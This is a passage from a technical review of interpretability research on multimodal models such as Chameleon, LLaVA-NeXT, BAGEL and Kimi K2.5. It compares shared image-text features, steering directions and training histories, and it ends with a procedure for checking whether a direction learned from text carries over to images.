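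To find out when the spatial features developed, Batra and colleagues also removed the same directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2 that had not been instruction-tuned. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the later version. For "ahead of", the drop was the same in both versions. For "behind" and "facing", removal slightly improved the earlier version's accuracy.

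The researchers conclude that the model acquired most of these features during multimodal fine-tuning rather than inheriting them from its language model. But the earlier version already had a vision encoder and an adapter, so the comparison doesn't include a model that had learned only from text. The researchers also selected the features for their effects in the later version, which makes a larger drop there more likely. The comparison does show that the model relied on these features more after instruction tuning, whether or not they were new.

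### Features that respond to both in LLaVA-NeXT

A dictionary trained on both modalities can reveal individual shared features that an average reconstruction error would hide. Rajaram and colleagues trained dictionaries on image and text tokens from ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images, at five layers of a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Vicuna 7B. For a random sample of 250 dictionary features and neurons, people wrote separate descriptions of the images and the text that activated each one, then judged whether the two descriptions matched.

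The proportion of dictionary features whose text and image descriptions matched rose with depth, as did the proportion of neurons. The researchers describe the two modalities as "quite disjoint" but increasingly shared in deeper layers. However, matching descriptions don't show that a feature affects the output in the same way for text and images.

One experiment tested whether adding a direction to every image token could make LLaVA-NeXT describe one kind of object as another. Directions calculated from images worked. For example, with a direction towards "pizza" added, the model described a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic scene. Directions calculated from text, using either the output vectors of the two class names or the residual stream when the model processes those names, worked no better than a random direction.

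This is the most direct evidence against a common code in an adapter-based model, and it agrees with Kachko and colleagues' weak results for text-derived directions at layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5. However, processing a class name such as "dog" on its own may not produce the direction that the model uses when the word appears in a full sentence. A direction that takes the later layers into account, like the one that worked in GLM-5.2, might do better.

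The layer at which features are changed may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of direction. When Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens to zero at a given layer, performance dropped severely in the early layers but barely changed after layer 12. By then, the necessary image information seems to have reached the text tokens. Features that respond to both images and text become common in later layers, where changing them at image tokens can have little effect on the answer.

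The late match in Gemma-2 could have the same limitation, because Gemma's text tokens may also retrieve most of the image information by the middle layers, before the match appears at layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues didn't intervene on the model, so their results can't show whether it uses the text features that appear there. The measure in LLaVA-NeXT scores whether a description is coherent, so a fluent description of the wrong object would still score well.

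### Counting shared features

Counting the dictionary features that respond to both images and text seems the simplest way to compare native and adapter-based models. No study found so far has done this for both under the same conditions.

*SAE-V* comes close to comparing shared features in the two kinds of model. To select training data, Lou and colleagues identify features that are active on at least one text token and one image token, and they applied the method to both LLaVA-NeXT and Chameleon. They report how much the selected data improved each model but not how many such features each model had. The counts would be hard to compare anyway, because the layers and dictionary sizes differ. The requirement is also weak, since a feature could meet it by being active on a dog's fur in pictures and on commas in text.

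*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses a narrower test on LLaVA 1.5. For each of several ImageNet classes, it compares the 1% of features most active on images with the 1% most active on text. The two sets overlap for most of the classes examined. The experiment is exploratory and covers only an adapter-based model. Features that are active on almost every input could also appear in both sets, so the test would need a comparison between mismatched classes.

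The number of shared features found also depends on the type of dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) examines CLIP and three other vision-language encoders, whose image and text vectors already match in meaning. Standard sparse autoencoders still learned mostly separate features for the two modalities. Another method, matching pursuit, chooses one dictionary entry at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. Its first steps accounted for what is specific to each modality, and later steps found shared features, such as one for "zebra". A standard dictionary could therefore miss shared features in Chameleon too.

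Researchers can also train a dictionary to favour shared entries. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) does this for CLIP-type models by encouraging an image and its caption to activate the same entries, and finds more multimodal concepts as a result. But a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) argues that a concept can have different directions for images and text even in a joint embedding space. An entry counted as one shared feature might then be a compromise between two directions.

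To compare native and adapter-based models fairly, researchers would train the same type of dictionary on both, at several matching depths and after subtracting each modality's average. They would count only features that respond to the same concept in both modalities, and use mismatched concepts to estimate how many would match by chance. They would then need to intervene on some of those features in both modalities. In adapter-based models, they would have to change the image tokens in the early layers, while the text tokens still depend on them.

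## What this means for interpreting unified models

Most of the evidence about native models comes from Chameleon and Emu3, which both turn images into low-level discrete codes. Many newer models instead combine language models with diffusion, because discrete codes limit the quality of generated images, according to *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026). Before applying a tool made for text to one of these models, researchers need to know how its developers built it.

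### What is known about current models

Developers call many current models "native", including some that started from a pretrained language model. For example, the developers' report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes "a native multimodal model built upon Kimi K2", which is a language model. Joint training continued from a Kimi K2 checkpoint near the end of its 15 trillion tokens of text-only training. Visual data was therefore introduced late, although the developers' own comparison of timings favoured an early start.

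Its vision encoder was also trained with text before joint training. It started from SigLIP and was then trained on about 1 trillion tokens, mostly to help a smaller language model produce captions and other text about images. A short stage then trained only the adapter connecting the encoder to Kimi K2.

Less is clear about its successor, Kimi K3. In its launch post, Kimi (2026) claims "native vision capabilities" but gives neither the order of training nor the type of encoder. *Kimi K3*, a summary of the later technical report by the newsletter arxiviq, says that the encoder was trained from scratch by next-token prediction, and that a version starting from SigLIP had made training less stable. If this second-hand account is right, Kimi K3's encoder never learned to match images with captions as SigLIP does, but it still learned from predicting text, so its vectors could be just as closely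 tied to words as SigLIP's.

The available descriptions of Qwen3.5 come from other teams. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), which builds on Qwen3.5, describes it as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video, but this doesn't establish whether training began with text alone. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing with Structured and Native Multimodal Qwen* (2026) adds that Qwen3.5 maps the encoder's vectors into the language model once, at the input, whereas Qwen3-VL adds visual information again at several depths. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about a later model, which starts from Qwen3.5's language model and vision encoder. Its developers first freeze the language model while they train the adapters and encoders, then train on about 4 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video.

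*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 as early-fusion models. Kimi K2.5 started from a text model, so the label doesn't show that Llama 4 or Gemini trained on images from the first step.

Most models that both read and generate images also started from pretrained models. BAGEL, an open model used in several interpretability studies, has a backbone derived from Qwen2.5 (*Planning with Unified Multimodal Models*, 2025). It reads images through SigLIP 2 but generates them as a variational autoencoder's compressed vectors (*Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, 2026). The two tasks have separate weights, but all tokens can attend to one another. *G²TR* (2026) describes a similar division in InternVL-U, which adds an image-generation module to an existing multimodal model. *HiUni* (2026) also starts from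 a vision-language model but uses one visual pathway for both tasks, with an extra route for local detail.

The research models by Tong and colleagues and in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* are the main exceptions, because their transformers train from scratch.

In the table, a dash marks a point that these accounts leave open. The developer may have published the answer elsewhere.

| Model | When images enter | Encoding of input images | Generates images | Same transformer weights for both |
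|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | After text-only pretraining | Vectors from an encoder that started from SigLIP | No | Yes, with a choice of 384 experts |
| Kimi K3 | – | Vectors from an encoder trained from scratch (second-hand) | – | Yes, with a choice of 896 experts (second-hand) |
| Qwen3.5 | Interleaved training, starting point unclear | Vectors from a vision encoder | – | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Already present in Qwen3.5 | Vectors from Qwen3.5's encoder | – | – |
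| Llama 4 and Gemini | Listed as early fusion | – | – | – |
| BAGEL | After text-only pretraining | Vectors from SigLIP 2 | Yes | Separate weights for reading and generating |
| InternVL-U | Before image generation, in an existing multimodal model | Separate encoders for reading and generating | Yes | Separate module for generating |
| *HiUni* | Before image generation, in an existing multimodal model | One semantic encoder for both tasks | Yes | Yes |
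| Tong and colleagues; *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* | From the start | Vectors from SigLIP 2 by default | Yes | Attention only, by default |

### What the three views predict

The three views differ most on native unified models. The predictions below are inferences from each view, and the last column lists the closest tests so far.

| Tool | If joint training keeps images and text apart | If early joint training ties them together | If text already supplies the features | Closest tests |
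|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary trained on text | Fails on image tokens, even after centring | Works after centring, and better than in late-introduction models | Works about as well as in late-introduction models | Failed on Chameleon and Anole, without centring |
| Probe or steering vector learned from text | Works only at text tokens that have received image information | Works at image tokens, and better than in late-introduction models | Works at image tokens about as well as in late-introduction models | Word vectors changed the colours Chameleon reported |
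| Tracing how image content reaches an answer | Leads to a few tokens | Leads to many image tokens | Leads to many image tokens | One main token in Chameleon, a weaker version in Emu3 |

Centring would remove the offset that may have made the text dictionary fail on Chameleon, but it wouldn't help if each concept had a different direction in each modality. *Same Concept, Different Directions* writes this possibility as

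image = Σ z(i) · φ(i)

text = Σ z(i) · ψ(i)

Here z(i) is the strength of concept i, which is the same for a picture and its description, φ(i) is the concept's direction in images, and ψ(i) is its direction in text. If the two directions for "dog" are at right angles, a text dictionary's "dog" entry can't detect the image direction, however strongly the model represents the dog. The paper applies this to joint image-text embeddings, and it is an open question whether this also describes a native unified model.

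Steering vectors have given mixed results. Text-derived directions did no better than random ones when applied to LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens, but word vectors for colours worked in Chameleon when they replaced the whole activation. Gan and colleagues (2025) improved visual understanding with steering vectors from text, according to Zhang and colleagues, who removed Chameleon's image-text direction during navigation problems.

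Another of their results bears on the third view. They calculated an image-text direction in Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model. Accuracy on spatial problems fell by 18.5 points more than accuracy on control problems. Evidently, the language model had learned to make some use of that direction from text, before it received any images. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B had almost no effect, and they conclude that multimodal training made Chameleon depend on that direction. But Chameleon was trained from scratch, so it has LLaMA's general design without its weights. A direction from one has no particular meaning in the other, so we would expect Chameleon's direction to act like a random one in LLaMA, whatever LLaMA had learned.

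*Kimi K2.5* reports that fine-tuning on text-only examples was enough for the model to start using tools on images, and in preliminary experiments this worked much better than fine-tuning that included images. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks also raised the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of science questions in text, from 84.3 to 86.4. *Kimi K2.5* credits joint pretraining, but doesn't repeat the experiment on a model with a different training history. A general skill, such as writing code to measure an object, could also transfer without any shared feature for the object itself.

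### Why the single-token channel may not carry over

Serra and colleagues found that image content passes through the end-of-image token, a "narrow gate," in models with discrete low-level codes. With this gate, researchers could monitor or edit one vector instead of hundreds, and Serra and colleagues mention easier tracing and steering as advantages. They didn't test native models with continuous higher-level encodings, models with diffusion decoders, or the route from text to images, so the finding may not extend to those cases.

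There are good reasons to expect a difference in the models by Tong and colleagues. Unlike in Chameleon, all the tokens of one image can attend to one another, and none has to predict the next. Each image token can therefore use the whole picture from the first layer, which removes one likely reason for collecting a summary at the end of the image. The frozen encoder has also already processed the picture. This expectation is inferred from the design, and the text might still come to depend on a few tokens for another reason.

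BAGEL complicates interpretation because it can represent the same picture with two sets of tokens, one from SigLIP 2 and one from the autoencoder. In a task that uses both, such as image editing, the output could depend on either. Blocking one set might have little effect because the other still provides the information.

Researchers can't identify the channel from attention weights alone. In Emu3's early and final layers, a few tokens that give the image's size receive 10% to 40% of the text's attention to the image part of the prompt. Yet these tokens encode almost nothing about which animal the image shows. Chameleon's 32nd image token also receives attention without encoding the animal. To find the channel in a new model, researchers would have to block different groups of tokens in turn, including all the image tokens together, and measure how the answers change.

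To study image generation, researchers would have to trace information in the other direction, from the prompt to the image tokens. Diffusion makes this harder because the model updates the whole image many times. Tong and colleagues use 25 steps, and the prompt may matter more at some steps than at others.

### Reading and generating in BAGEL and Janus-Pro

Zhang and colleagues also examined BAGEL and Janus-Pro, a relative of Janus. Both models use different image tokens for reading and generating, so the researchers calculated a separate image-text direction for each task. They then gave the models problems in text only, reduced the activations' component along one direction in several late layers, and calculated

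selectivity = change in control accuracy − change in spatial accuracy

A positive selectivity means the removal hurt performance on spatial problems more than on controls such as evaluating logical expressions. In BAGEL, halving the component along the generation direction gave a selectivity of 16.8 points. The reading direction gave −10.9 points, which was not statistically significant. In Janus-Pro, the generation direction had a selectivity of 8 points.

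A probe on BAGEL's reading direction reached 73% accuracy, so the direction still contained usable information. Someone relying on the probe alone might have concluded that BAGEL uses this direction for spatial reasoning. Removing larger sets of directions from the reading pathway hurt performance on the controls at least as much as on the spatial problems, so the researchers suggest that spatial information there is mixed with information for other tasks.

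They conclude that learning to generate images concentrates spatial information in one direction. But removing BAGEL's generation direction also lowered accuracy by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and by 25.2 points on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, so the direction evidently affects much more than spatial tasks. The compared models also differ in their encoders and weights, so image generation may not be the cause of the contrast.

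After removing the generation direction, the researchers amplified 16 directions from the reading pathway to test whether that pathway could compensate for the loss. Spatial accuracy recovered by 6.9 points and control accuracy by 5.1. Because the gains were similar, they look more like a general improvement than the return of a particular spatial feature.

Because all these problems were text only, the study can't show whether BAGEL has one "dog" feature that is active both when it reads a photograph of a dog and when it draws one. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) does examine visual features, and its probes suggest that training a model to generate images improves the features it uses to read them. The same model generates images less well than one trained only for generation, and the paper suggests that the pretrained language model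 lets reading dominate the features the two tasks share. These results are evidence that the tasks affect each other, but they don't identify a feature that both use. No study found so far measures such features directly.

Measuring them would require some care with noise. Tong and colleagues train their model on mixtures of an image's vectors, z₀, and random noise, ε:

z(t) = (1 − t) · ε + t · z₀

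Generation runs from pure noise at t = 0 to a complete image at t = 1. A "dog" feature might be active throughout reading but appear only partway through generation. Researchers would therefore need to compare the two tasks at several values of t and subtract a separate average for each.

### Checking a model before reusing a text-based tool

If a researcher has learned a direction for "dog" from text in a new unified model, a short series of checks would show whether it is reasonable to use that direction on photographs.

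The researcher should record when images entered training, how the model encodes them, whether it generates them, and which weights image and text tokens share. The last item needs detail because, as *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) shows, weights reserved for images can be in an encoder before the transformer or inside the transformer's own layers, and the encoder may be frozen, trained further, or trained from scratch. If the encoder learned from captions, the researcher should also take measurements at its output.

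**Centre the activations.** The researcher collects 100 photographs and 100 written descriptions for each of 20 animals, choosing photographs that contain no writing. The photographs should enter the model in the normal way. Zhang and colleagues found no effect in the larger Chameleon when they estimated its image-text direction from artificial sequences of image codes, but a strong one when they used real images. At each layer, the researcher then calculates

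i(dog) = average for dog photographs − average for all photographs

t(dog) = average for dog descriptions − average for all descriptions

and does the same for the other 19 animals. The offset that this removes can be large. In BAGEL, 47% to 58% of the activations' squared length lay along the generation direction before Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average, and about 0.4% to 3% afterwards.

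A test for shared features should compare matched and mismatched concepts. The cosine between the image vector i(dog) and the text vector t(dog) should be higher than the cosine between i(dog) and the text vector for any other animal. With 20 animals, t(dog) would rank first by chance one time in 20. Two animals wouldn't be enough, because with only dogs and cats in equal numbers, centring makes t(cat) exactly −t(dog), so the mismatched cosine is always the matched one with its sign reversed.

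**Intervene across modalities.** The researcher takes the direction from "dog" to "cat" in text,

v = (t(cat) − t(dog)) / ‖t(cat) − t(dog)‖

and measures how far dog and cat photographs extend along it. Say the averages are 6 for dogs and 10 for cats (made-up numbers). The researcher adds 4v to the activations at the dog's image tokens and asks which animal the picture shows. Removing everything along v would be a cruder test, because most of the 6 could be an offset common to all photographs. If the two averages were equal, v wouldn't distinguish dogs from cats in images, and there would be no reason to use it on them.

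If the feature is shared, the answer should change to "cat" while the model still reports the animal's colour and the background correctly. A random direction of the same length should have little effect. The researcher also needs to apply v, the difference between the text averages, to written descriptions of dogs to confirm that it changes answers about text. The reverse test applies the direction from photographs to written descriptions.

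A failure at one layer isn't decisive, because the text tokens may already contain the relevant image information, as in LLaVA-NeXT. The researcher should start with early layers and continue until blocking the image tokens no longer affects the answer. If directions learned from photographs change the answers at those layers but directions learned from text don't, the researcher probably needs a separate tool for images.

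To test image generation, the researcher can ask the model to draw a dog on grass and apply v at the word "dog" in the prompt. If the model draws a cat on grass instead, the direction also affects generation. The researcher can then apply v to the image tokens during generation to test whether the model uses the same direction in those tokens, although this is less likely to work in BAGEL because it has separate weights for generation.

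A positive result supports using the "dog" direction on photographs at the layers where it worked. A dictionary has thousands of other entries, and the "dog" result is weak evidence about the ones for spatial relations or abstract ideas. The researcher would need to repeat the test on the concepts that matter for the task.
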